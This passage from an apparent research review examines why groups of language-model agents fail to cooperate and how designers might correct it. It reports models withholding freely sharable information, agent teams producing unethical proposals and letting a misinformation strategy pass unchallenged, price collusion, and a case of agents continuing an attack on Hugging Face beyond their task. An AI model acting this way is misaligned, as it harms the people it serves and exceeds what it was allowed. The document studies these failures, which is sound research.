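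It describes three ways in which it might not be. People or their agents might lock in a way of bargaining before they understand its consequences. Suppose both bakery owners tell their agents to reject any settlement below 60, and neither can change the instruction later. The agents obey and go to court, although either owner would have chosen differently if she had known about the other's instruction. The agents might also unintentionally distort what their principals want, for instance by convincing them that a rival is hostile. Or a catastrophe might leave people unable to correct an agent that has misunderstood their wishes.

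Alignment may not be necessary for avoiding conflict either. The Center suggests that fairly coarse changes to training might make an AI less spiteful or less inclined to take risks, even if its developers fail to give it the goals they intended (a later section considers training against spite). An agent that has learned to place the largest order regardless of what its owner wants can still settle the contract dispute, as long as it gains nothing from its rival's losses.

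## What happens when language models work in groups?

Agents working for two different bakeries can fail to cooperate because they have different goals. Researchers have also studied groups in which every agent is a copy of the same model, so differences between models can't explain a failure. In four experiments from 2026, such groups left easy work undone, broke rules that single agents mostly followed, and used up an energy reserve they depended on. The copies may have failed because they had different roles or information, shared an unintended objective, or lacked skill, and these causes are hard to tell apart.

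### Withholding help that costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built a game in which agents lose nothing by helping each other, unlike in a social dilemma. Ten copies of a model work at an imaginary company for 20 rounds, and each starts with some of the company's 100 pieces of information. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces, most of which other agents hold at first. A public directory lists who has what. Agents can send as many messages as they like, and they keep a copy of any piece they send. Each agent earns $10,000 for each task it submits and nothing for sharing, but every agent's prompt includes an instruction to cooperate and maximise the total revenue.

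The best policy is to ask for every missing piece, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. Each task then takes two rounds, so the group can complete about 200 tasks (10 × 2 × 20/2). A program that followed this policy averaged slightly more, 204, because the pieces gradually spread and some tasks needed no requests.

Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from incompetence. In one version, a program requested every missing piece for the agents, so they only had to share and submit. In the other, a program answered every request truthfully, so they only had to ask and submit. They also tried two remedies, spelling out the best policy in the prompt and paying the sender $1,000 for each piece shared. The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of 204.

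| Model | No help | Automatic requests | Automatic sharing | Policy spelled out | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
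| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was bad at asking for it, so it benefited from automatic requests but not from automatic sharing. OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when a program shared the information and very badly when o3 had to share it. It answered about 60% of requests. At that rate, an agent that needs four pieces of information receives all four only 0.6⁴ ≈ 13% of the time.

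The models also wrote private notes before acting. A keyword search found talk of withholding or leverage in 39% of o3's notes and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. Such notes may rationalise o3's choices instead of causing them, but they are consistent with its behaviour, including its response to the bonus, which nearly tripled its output.

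The case against the other two models that Yadav and colleagues class as uncooperative, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, is weaker. With automatic requests, o3-mini's output fell from 50% to 17%, although its freedom to share was the same as before. Talk of withholding appeared in only 0.1% of its notes. It also left 39% of its ready tasks unsubmitted, and GPT-5-mini left 30%, although both submitted practically everything when sharing was automatic. An agent that already has all four pieces and doesn't submit the task isn't withholding anything from anyone. Perhaps the flood of requests distracted these models. GPT-5-mini also gained more from clear instructions than from the bonus, which suggests that part of its problem was not knowing what to do. (The same doubt applies to o3, which left more than half of its ready tasks unsubmitted in both versions where it had to do the sharing.)

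Even for o3, it remains uncertain what objective the model learned. An agent that cared only about its own revenue would be indifferent to sharing, unless it expected others to share only in exchange. It would then have a reason to hold pieces back, and nine copies with the same expectation would do the same, confirming that expectation. The bonus would help in either case, so its success doesn't show whether o3 had the wrong goal or a wrong belief about its partners.

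The prompt may have encouraged rivalry by showing each agent a board with everyone's revenue. Hiding the board, the public messages and the agent's own earlier notes raised o3's output by 22% and GPT-4.1-mini's by 114%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%. The board can therefore explain only a small part of o3's shortfall.

The paper's data don't establish that more capable models cooperate less, although its title suggests this. The correlation between output and a general capability rating was 0.16. With only eight models, that is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

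### Groups that break rules their members follow

A group can also do its job well while breaking rules. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups with single agents on 12 tasks. In ten of them, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. Copies of one model played managers, specialists and interns who emailed each other, and one copy wrote the final text. The single agent got a list of the same roles and had to simulate their discussion before writing. The researchers based each client's request on a case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. For example, a regional bank wanted to grow and raise its profits, which Countrywide Financial had allegedly done through discriminatory lending.

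In each of the other two tasks, a project manager and several coders built a program. One had to recommend the 50 news articles that would get the most views, from a collection in which false stories tended to be more popular. The other decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

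A language model graded the proposals for business value and for ethics. It based the ethics score on principles from Claude's constitution, so that score measures how well a proposal follows a published specification. The researchers scored the programs by measuring views or costs for business value, and false articles or missed sepsis cases for ethics.

Groups of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher than single agents on business and lower on ethics. Part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Excluding refusals narrowed the gap in the consultancy tasks from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale. People also rated the groups lower when they judged 74 of the proposals by what would happen if somebody carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the groups 0.38 and the single agents 0.72, a somewhat smaller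 gap than the model judge's 0.42 and 0.85.

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and identified two causes, the first of which was the division of work. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, but agents with a narrow task, such as a financial projection, did their part without mentioning them. On the news task, single agents mostly combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while groups mostly used the predictions alone. A manager that hands out subtasks writes a new specified utility for each agent and, like a human designer, can leave things out.

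The other cause was that agents who noticed a problem didn't correct those who hadn't. In the consultancy, agents ignored colleagues' emails about ethics and then stopped writing to those colleagues. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the proposal without comment.

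The results for a newer model weaken any general conclusion. The table shows how much lower groups scored on ethics than single agents did, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News | 0.142 | 0.142 |

With Opus 4.5, single agents and groups became more careful by the same amount on the news task, so the gap between them didn't change. On the other two tasks, the gap nearly disappeared. OpenAI's models showed no general gap, but this was because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini's groups often failed to send an email in the right format.

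"More effective but less aligned" is also closer to one finding than two. Shen and colleagues built the software tasks so that no agent or group could fully satisfy both goals. A group that gets more views will usually recommend more false stories, so the experiment mainly shows that groups struck a different balance between the goals than single agents did.

### When nobody is responsible for the whole

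Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why the balance differed. Several of them had worked on the earlier study, so this is more a continuation than an independent check. They tested five Claude models on versions of the same tasks. In the software tasks, a project manager divided the program into eight parts, one for each of eight coders, who couldn't contact each other.

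In the sepsis task, the agents had two goals, to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both, so they had to decide which to give up. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating n patients costs an average of 500 + 35n dollars per patient, so the budget covers only 14 treatments, enough to catch at most half the cases. Catching 95% requires treating at least 27 patients, which raises the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient.

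Single agents usually gave up more of the budget. The table's first column shows how many more sepsis cases their programs caught than an ordinary team's, in percentage points. The other columns show how much each change improved the team.

| Model | Single agent's lead | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Document and lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 78.9 | 84.2 |
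| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 15.8 | 23.1 | 29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 7.3 | 37.6 | 36.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 19.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 10.5 | −0.6 | 10.9 |

The most reliable remedy was to combine a safety lead with a safety document. The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. In the safety document, the manager set out the system's safety requirements before dividing the work. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety.

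Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on bystanders who don't help in an emergency because others are present. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did each of these less often than single agents, even though each team had nine agents.

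Averaged over the five models, single agents led by 24.1 points. Among runs with the same record of testing, noticing and fixing, they led by only 3.9 points, so the researchers estimated that these three behaviours account for 84% of the lead. On the news task, the lead fell only from 12.4 points to 10.4 in the same comparison, and the drop was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation for the lead on the first task, but at best a minor one on the news task.

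Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that the 84% isn't a causal estimate, because they observed these behaviours and didn't assign them at random. The model that read the transcripts also knew how each run had ended, which could have biased its judgement, although it had to support each finding with a quotation. The remedies provide better evidence of cause and effect because the researchers chose which teams got them. The safety lead changed how often teams tested and fixed the program. The document had little effect on how often they did so, and seems to have worked by making agents more cautious in general.

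Most teams had no agent whose job included the whole result. The coders were able to build a safer program, since the same model did so when it worked alone. It would be misleading to say they had the wrong goals, because developers train models to do what they are asked and leave other things alone, and a coder that rewrites a colleague's work uninvited can do harm too.

### Draining a shared reserve

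The agents in these teams had a common goal. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) instead told each of four agents to look after its own electricity supply. Each agent has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needs 10 at night, so it is 2.75 short, and the group is 11 short. The agents can draw on a shared reserve that starts at 30 kWh and holds up to 60. They can also switch off some of their demand. Costly energy from the public grid has to cover any demand that the reserve can't meet.

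The reserve refills by rS(1 − S/60) each round, where S is its current level and r sets the speed. It refills fastest when half full and not at all when empty. With r = 0.611, the most it can gain in a round is 0.611 × 30 × 0.5 = 9.17 kWh. If the group always takes 11, the level sinks slowly at first, then faster as the refill shrinks, and the reserve runs out in round 10. If each agent takes 0.46 kWh less, the reserve stays at 30. (Both figures ignore wear, which slowly reduces the reserve's capacity.)

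Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.3 for 24 rounds, with ten runs per condition and 180 in total. The table shows how far the reserve fell below its most productive level, averaged over the run. A score of 0 means it never fell below that level, and 1 means it was always empty.

| Highest possible refill per round | GPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
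| 13.75 kWh | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 11.00 kWh | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

All three models preserved the reserve when they could do so without giving anything up, and overused it otherwise. In the last condition, 29 of the 30 groups emptied it. Because of this early overuse, more than 93% of the fallback energy came in the second half of the run.

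Whether they were worse off overall is less certain. To keep the reserve at 30 kWh, they would have had to switch off about 1.83 × 24 = 44 kWh of demand. The utility function that the researchers use for comparison counts a kilowatt-hour of switched-off demand as half the loss of a kilowatt-hour of fallback energy, so this would have lowered utility by about 22. The Gemini and Grok groups lost more than that through fallback energy alone (39.7 and 28.4). The GPT groups lost 16.8 through fallback energy, plus half of whatever demand they switched off, which might or might not bring their total above 22. But the run ended at round 24, and a group with an empty reserve would have kept losing utility in later rounds.

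Selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that four purely self-interested agents would preserve the reserve with a discount factor of 0.95, at which service ten rounds away counts for 60% of its full value. With a factor of 0.90, at which it counts for 35%, they would drain the reserve much as the models did. The models therefore behaved like impatient agents, but poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills would produce the same behavior.

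Poor planning seems to explain much of Gemini's shortfall, which dropped from 0.455 to 0.102 when the researchers set it to reason for longer with the instructions unchanged. GPT and Grok didn't improve. The agents also couldn't communicate, and each one's instructions covered only its own supply, so even good planners would have had to trust the others to hold back. Since all 180 runs used four agents, they don't show whether one agent in charge of all four households would have managed the reserve better.

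### Does alignment carry over from agents to groups?

Shen and colleagues conclude that alignment "does not compose by default", meaning that aligned agents can form a misaligned group, just as light bricks can form a heavy wall. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues had already argued in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) that an agent's alignment depends on the other agents it interacts with. In their example, agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics firm all want to deliver aid after an earthquake, but each government wants its own citizens served first. The prisoner's dilemma also illustrates this for agents with different principals. The team experiments add the case of a group with one principal and one task.

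One clear counterexample is enough to show that a group of aligned models isn't always aligned, and Shen and colleagues say they claim only that such cases exist. Most of the objections concern how common the problem is, which is a separate question.

The tasks are artificial. In Srinivasan and colleagues' news task, the agents had to keep false stories to 5% of a list of 50, but the test set contained only 45 genuine articles, so any full list was at least 10% false. The target for views could not be met either. Real projects also have conflicting goals, but a human team could ask the client which one matters more. These experiments show what agent teams do when forced to choose, but they provide little evidence of how often teams would face such a choice.

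At least one related case has occurred outside the laboratory. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) recounts how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. Some of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on anyway. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". This agent resembles the consultants who went along with their colleagues, although nobody knows whether it would have stopped on its own.

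The prompts also invited some of this behaviour. A client who asks for the highest profit will get proposals that favour profit. But the single agents had the same client, so the request can't by itself explain why groups went further. The objection is stronger against the energy experiment, where the prompt told agents to protect their own supply and never asked them to cooperate. Draining the reserve was a failure of planning and coordination, and it isn't good evidence that aligned agents become misaligned in a group.

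Some of the failures, such as GPT-5-mini's badly formatted emails, plainly reflect a lack of skill. Großmann, who believes that alignment doesn't generally compose, warns that a harmful outcome alone can't establish misalignment, because an aligned system can also cause harm by accident. He recommends specifying the target in advance. The consultancy tasks do this reasonably well, since the graders compared each proposal with a published document. The sepsis programs are harder to judge because a missed case could result from a decision to save money or from a failure to test the program, and the transcripts suggest that both occurred.

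The most serious objection is that the single agents may not have been aligned in the first place. If a model's good behaviour is fragile, any change of setting might disturb it, including a move into a group. The results for Opus 4.5 support this view, because this better-trained model nearly closed the gap on two of the three kinds of task. The later results for Mythos Preview, the most capable model that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, don't support it, because that model had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task. Nobody could have predicted either gap from how the model behaved when it worked alone. The two studies organised their teams differently, so their gaps aren't directly comparable, but together they give little reason to expect better models to solve the problem by themselves.

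An experiment could show how much the group matters. Researchers could give a single agent one coder's narrow subtask and tell it that a program, not a colleague, will supply the other parts. If the agent still ignores the safety of the whole program, the narrow assignment is causing the failure, and the same failure should appear wherever people give a model a small piece of a larger job. If the agent checks the whole program only when it has no colleagues, the presence of other agents is the cause.

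## Can a designer correct the problem by changing rewards, training or incentives?

The fine at the mill failed because agent A had never learned to care about fines. Other corrections also depend on the agents' goals. Extra reward helps only if the agent learns the intended lesson from it, and a payment helps only if the agent wants the money. Some changes to the rules of interaction depend less on the agents' goals, so they are more reliable when a designer has misjudged one of the agents.

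### Shaping rewards without changing the game

Training is slow when reward arrives only at the end of a long task, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress. These rewards can keep an agent from finishing the task. In a three-state example from Marklund and colleagues, an agent that earned a reward of 5 per step for being close to its goal stayed there instead of going on to the goal.

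*Potential-based shaping*, which came up earlier as a change to the rewards that leaves the ranking of policies intact, avoids this trap. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), with 0 for any final state, and moving from s to s′ earns agent i an extra reward of

Fᵢ(s, s′) = γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s)

If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a state near the goal has a potential of 10, an agent that waits there receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 per step, so the shaping gives it no reason to stay.

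Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that, in games with several players and many states, this kind of shaping leaves the game with exactly the same Nash equilibria. They also proved that the formula is necessary. A shaping reward that depends on the two states in any other way may change the equilibria of some game.

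Under the theorem, shaping preserves bad equilibria as well as good ones. Suppose the two flour agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with γ = 0.9. Their designer assigns a potential of 10 to the state "both cooperated last round" and 0 to every other state. Each agent gains 9 when the pair first cooperates. If they continue, each loses 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. If one of them defects in the next round, both lose 10, which is also worth 9 after discounting. The later losses cancel the bonus whatever the agents do, so defecting in every round is still an equilibrium. Potential-based shaping can speed up learning, but it cannot remove a social dilemma.

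The theorem also does not determine which equilibrium the agents will reach when there are several. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes that agents learning independently with some noise tend to settle on the equilibrium that is safer when a partner is unpredictable, even if another would give everyone a higher reward.

The guarantee also assumes that the designer knows the agents' discount factor. In the storeroom example, an error of 0.01 in that factor was enough for the shaping terms to reverse the agent's behaviour. The theorem is about rewards, so it does not help if the agent has learned a different objective from the one its rewards describe.

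### Sharing rewards

To remove the dilemma, the designer has to change what an agent gains by defecting. One way is to give each agent its own payoff plus a fraction w of its partner's, which rewards it for behaving like the altruist that played against grim trigger. In the flour game, that altruist preferred to cooperate with a cooperator when w was above 2/3. If B defects, A gets 5w for cooperating and 1 + w for defecting, so A does better by cooperating when w is above 1/4. When w is above 2/3, cooperating is therefore A's best choice whatever B does.

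Suppose the designer trains both agents with w = 0.7. B learns exactly this weight, but A already tended to subtract half of its partner's payoff from its own, perhaps because earlier training had rewarded it for outdoing other buyers. If the new reward adds to the old tendency, A ends up with a weight of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

| A's weight on B's payoff | Both cooperate | Only A defects | Only B defects | Both defect |
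|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (intended) | 5.1 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 (learned) | 3.6 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

With a weight of 0.2, A prefers to defect whether B cooperates (5.0 against 3.6) or defects (1.2 against 1.0). B cooperates whatever A does, so A's bakery gets 5 and B's gets 0.

The bakeries' average payoff is 2.5, compared with 1 if the designer had left both agents alone. But B's bakery has gone from 1 to 0, so its owner has a good reason to have the shaping removed, even though her agent learned it perfectly.

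A larger w would have compensated for this particular error. With w = 1.2, A's weight would be 0.7 and A would cooperate. But B's weight would be 1.2, so B would care more about the other bakery than about its own and would give up 1 to provide its rival with 0.9. The designer could instead estimate each agent's existing weight from its play before choosing w, as Abels and colleagues did, but the estimate would depend on assumptions about how the agent makes decisions.

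### Learning what agents want by paying them

Paying agents is a more active way to find out what they want. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers an outside organiser who knows which actions the agents can take but not how they value the results. She watches them play the same game many times and can pay them for particular actions.

Her method requires the agents to be *no-regret learners*, but they don't have to be in equilibrium. An agent's regret is how much better it would have done by always taking the single best fixed action. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Many standard learning algorithms have this property, even when the agent doesn't know its own utilities at the start.

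Suppose a bakery's agent values the fast mill at 0.5 and the slow mill at 0.4, on a scale where flour that is sure to arrive on time is worth 1. The organiser could raise the payment for the slow mill until the agent switches. This can fail because a no-regret learner responds to its whole history, so it may not switch until long after the payment is large enough.

Zhang and colleagues' organiser instead starts by paying 1 for either choice. After each round she slightly lowers the payment for what the agent chose and raises the other by the same amount. The agent is indifferent when the fast mill pays 0.95 and the slow one pays 1.05, because each choice is then worth 1.45 to it. Over many rounds, the payments average close to these values, and the difference of 0.1 between them equals the difference between the agent's utilities for the two mills.

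With several agents, the organiser studies one at a time, paying the others enough to hold their actions fixed. She also sends private signals so that each agent can separate its experience of being studied from its other experience. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many rounds. The number of rounds also grows with the number of combinations of actions, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this. Ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 combinations, so the procedure suits small groups best.

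Zhang and colleagues cite strong impossibility results for an organiser who can't offer payments and can influence a learner only through her own moves in the game. She can't recover its utility function unless she knows how the learner updates its behaviour, or unless the game has certain convenient properties.

Even with payments, the organiser learns only how an agent compares its own actions. In the flour game, she would find that A gains 2 by defecting if B cooperates and 1 if B defects. The gains are the same in a game where A gets 0 for cooperating whatever B does, 2 for defecting alone and 1 when both defect. If B's payoffs have the same form, both agents do better in that game when they both defect than when they both cooperate. The organiser can therefore predict the agents' choices perfectly and still not know whether cooperation would help them. She has to get that information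 from their principals.

### Does the agent value the payment?

Zhang and colleagues' method assumes that a payment adds its full amount to the agent's utility. Suppose each unit of money adds only half a unit. The payments then have to differ by 0.2 to make the agent indifferent between the mills, so the organiser infers a utility gap of 0.2 when the true gap is 0.1. This error matters only if she compares the agent's utilities with another agent's, because 0.2 is still the difference in payments needed to change the agent's choice.

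If the agent ignores money altogether, it keeps choosing the fast mill even when the organiser has lowered the payment for it to 0 and raised the other payment to 2, the limits in Zhang and colleagues' method. She then estimates that the agent's utilities for the two options differ by 2, which is impossible because both lie between 0 and 1. She can at least tell from this that the payments aren't working.

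Language models can respond very differently to the same incentive. In one simulation from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one agent fetched items in a warehouse and another packed them. Agents earned 10 points for each completed operation and lost 0.1 for each idle second. The packer was faster, so it often had nothing to do. As the packer, Gemini 2.5 Flash abandoned its role to fetch items in nine of ten runs, while GPT-4o mini kept to its role in all ten, even as its score fell.

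This doesn't show that GPT-4o mini valued points less. It is a weaker model and may have missed the opportunity, or it may have given more weight to its assigned role. Either way, a penalty that a designer had tuned on one model would have had a very different effect on the other. Zhou and Ackerman's results are another reason for caution, because their models did no better work when promised an outcome they ranked highly.

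### What it costs to steer a group

An organiser can eventually stop paying players in some games but not in others. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) uses a stag hunt in which two players get 5 each if both hunt and 2 each if both gather. If they choose differently, the hunter gets 0 and the gatherer 4. A player should hunt only if its partner is more than 2/3 likely to hunt. If that probability is 1/3, hunting is worth 1.67 on average and gathering 2.67, so the organiser has to offer a bonus of more than 1 for hunting. Once both players hunt reliably, the organiser can stop paying because either player would lose by switching.

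In the flour game, each agent gains 2 by abandoning mutual cooperation, so the designer would have to pay each of them at least 2 in every round and could never stop. Together the bakeries gain only 4 from cooperating, so the payments would use up the whole benefit. A fine would be cheaper, but the designer would need the power to impose it.

The organiser also needs to know how quickly the agents learn. Huang and colleagues simulated stag-hunt players that learned either slowly or quickly, and trained one payment strategy for each kind. They also trained an adaptive strategy that started without information about the players' learning speed and updated an estimate of it from their behaviour. The table shows how often each strategy brought the players to within 0.01 of the best outcome in 500 steps, and the total payments.

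| Payment strategy | Slow learners: success | Cost | Fast learners: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Designed for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Adaptive | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

Paying too little was a more serious mistake than paying too much. The strategy for fast learners failed with slow learners 87% of the time and still cost 7.6. The strategy for slow learners worked with both, but cost almost 50% more than necessary with fast learners. The adaptive strategy largely avoided both problems.

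Agents may also respond to the payments in ways that make steering harder. In another simulation, some of the ten agents learned more slowly when the payments were generous, which prolonged the payments. These agents could not be identified using small payments, because they behaved like the others when payments were below a certain threshold. Huang and colleagues' method chose payments that would distinguish the two types and identified them almost perfectly after 30 steps, while varying the payments at random took more than 300.

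These results assume that the organiser knows the game, including the agents' own rewards, and that the true learning rule is on her list of candidates. Zhang and colleagues drop the first assumption. Their organiser uses payments to learn the agents' utilities and then steers the agents, and her average result slowly approaches the best possible one. The guaranteed shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

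*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) presents a method for steering very large populations when the organiser knows neither the agents' rewards nor how their actions change their situation. Over time, the average distance from the desired behaviour shrinks towards zero, and so does the average amount paid beyond what is needed just to make that behaviour stable. But the model treats the agents as interchangeable, with the same reward function. That assumption fails in a market where purchasing agents come from different companies and some of them ignore payments or resent their rivals' gains.

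### Retraining the agents' preferences

A developer with access to the model can try to change its goals directly. Mazeika and colleagues did this with preferences they had measured through forced choices. They used language models to simulate a citizens' assembly whose members had profiles based on US census data, and recorded which outcomes the members preferred. They then trained a small Llama model to reproduce the assembly's choices. Afterwards, the model matched the assembly better on comparisons it had not seen in training, and it showed less political bias.

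The improvement on new comparisons is encouraging because it means the model did more than memorise answers. But the method assumes that a simulated assembly specifies what people want well, and that changing a model's choices between descriptions also changes how it acts. The second assumption may not hold, because Abels and colleagues' models looked generous in questionnaires but selfish in games. Retraining might therefore improve the questionnaire results without changing how the models play. A more convincing test would compare how the model treats other agents before and after retraining.

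The Center on Long-Term Risk has a less demanding proposal, which is to keep spite out of AI systems, even misaligned ones. The contract dispute over 100, in which a trial would leave A with an expected 50 and B with 30, shows how spiteful the agents can be and still settle. Suppose each agent's utility is its own money minus s times the other's.

| Spite (s) | A's share in settlements that both prefer to court |
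|---|---|
| 0 | 50 to 70 |
| 0.5 | 56.7 to 63.3 |
| 0.9 | 59.5 to 60.5 |
| 1.5 | None |

A settlement that both agents prefer exists whenever s is below 1, so the developer only has to keep the agents' spite below that level. This is much easier than instilling exactly the right goals. However, the range of acceptable settlements narrows as s rises, so agents with s close to 1 could easily fail to reach one.

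Spite could arise even if nobody deliberately rewards it. In a zero-sum game, an agent that tries to raise its own score behaves the same way as one that tries to lower its opponent's, and earns the same reward. An agent trained only on such games could learn either goal. The agent that learned to follow its partner between the coloured spheres had the same problem. If training also included games in which both players can gain, the two goals would lead to different actions, so training could reward the right one.

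### Telling the agents what to prioritise

Instructions are the easiest correction to make. Abels and colleagues changed how models played by giving them personas, and Willis and colleagues did so with group-minded instructions. It is less clear whether an agent will keep following instructions when it can gain by departing from them.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* includes a simulation designed to test this. Five agents share a server with a capacity of 20 units of computing power per round, and each requests between 2 and 8. If the requests add up to more than 20, every agent gets its request multiplied by (20/total)². The researchers varied how the prompt ranked two goals:

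- The self-first prompt put the agent's own task quality first and avoiding an overload second.
- The system-first prompt reversed that order.
- The third prompt gave both goals without ranking them.

Huang and colleagues describe the conflict between individual incentives and collective well-being as a highly prevalent risk in this simulation. The allocation formula accounts for this. If all five agents request 4, each gets 4. If one requests 8 instead, the total requested is 24, and that agent gets 8 × (20/24)² ≈ 5.6 while the others get about 2.8 each. If all five request 8, each gets only 2. Asking for more always increases an agent's own allocation, because its request is never larger than the other four combined. An agent that puts its own task quality first should therefore request 8 whatever the others do.

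The system-first prompt removes this temptation for an agent that follows it strictly. But it has to work on every agent, because one that ranks the goals differently gains at the expense of the rest. The server's owner could change the penalty instead. If the formula used the sixth power instead of the square, an agent that requested 8 while the others requested 4 each would get 2.7. It would get 4 by requesting 4, so it would have no reason to ask for more. The harsher rule would also cut the other four agents to 1.3 each whenever one agent made that mistake, so it suits agents that understand it.

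Prompts can also have effects that their author didn't foresee. In another of Huang and colleagues' simulations, three sellers set prices for identical goods over ten rounds and could message each other. The researchers classed a run as collusive if prices rose steadily or stayed high. One of five runs was collusive with a basic prompt, and none of five were when the prompt also told sellers to value long-term returns. When the researchers added a patient, reward-seeking persona to that advice, three of five runs were collusive. No prompt mentioned collusion. The samples are too small to show that the persona caused the increase, since a gap as large as three against none would occur by chance about one time in six.

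Charging a fee had a clearer effect in a simulation where three agents needed the same cheap computing time. An agent that had just finished a stage of its job could move another agent to the front of the queue. When this was free, the first and third agents tended to form an alliance that helped them both finish but left the second unable to complete its job. When it cost $80, the alliance was temporary and the second agent was left unable to finish in fewer runs. Huang and colleagues conclude that warnings and appeals to fairness are often not enough if the environment still rewards exploitation and nothing enforces the rule.

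### Changing the rules instead of the goals

Some rules make cooperation worthwhile even for an entirely selfish agent. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four kinds:

- *Repetition* keeps the same players together, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- *Reputation* gives them new partners each round and shows them how those partners have behaved. A fuller version also shows how the partners' own past partners behaved.
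- *Mediation* lets players hand their decision to a third party, whose plan is public and depends on who else has done so.
- *Contracts* let players agree in advance on payments to each other that depend on what they do.

In the last two, the agents propose mediators or contracts themselves and vote on them.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation and contracts can each support, in equilibrium, any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation can do the same if another round is likely enough. But universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so although the theorem shows that cooperation is possible, agents may not reach it.

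The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points in a prisoner's dilemma, a traveller's dilemma, a trust game and a public goods game, and paired the models in every combination. The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

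| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, simple version | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracts and mediation worked best in the mixed population. Repetition helped too, but much of its benefit disappeared when partners changed, even though players could look up each new partner's record. In the reputation games, the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners with no history, so they were not rewarding good behaviour. Cooperation also increased when another round became less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

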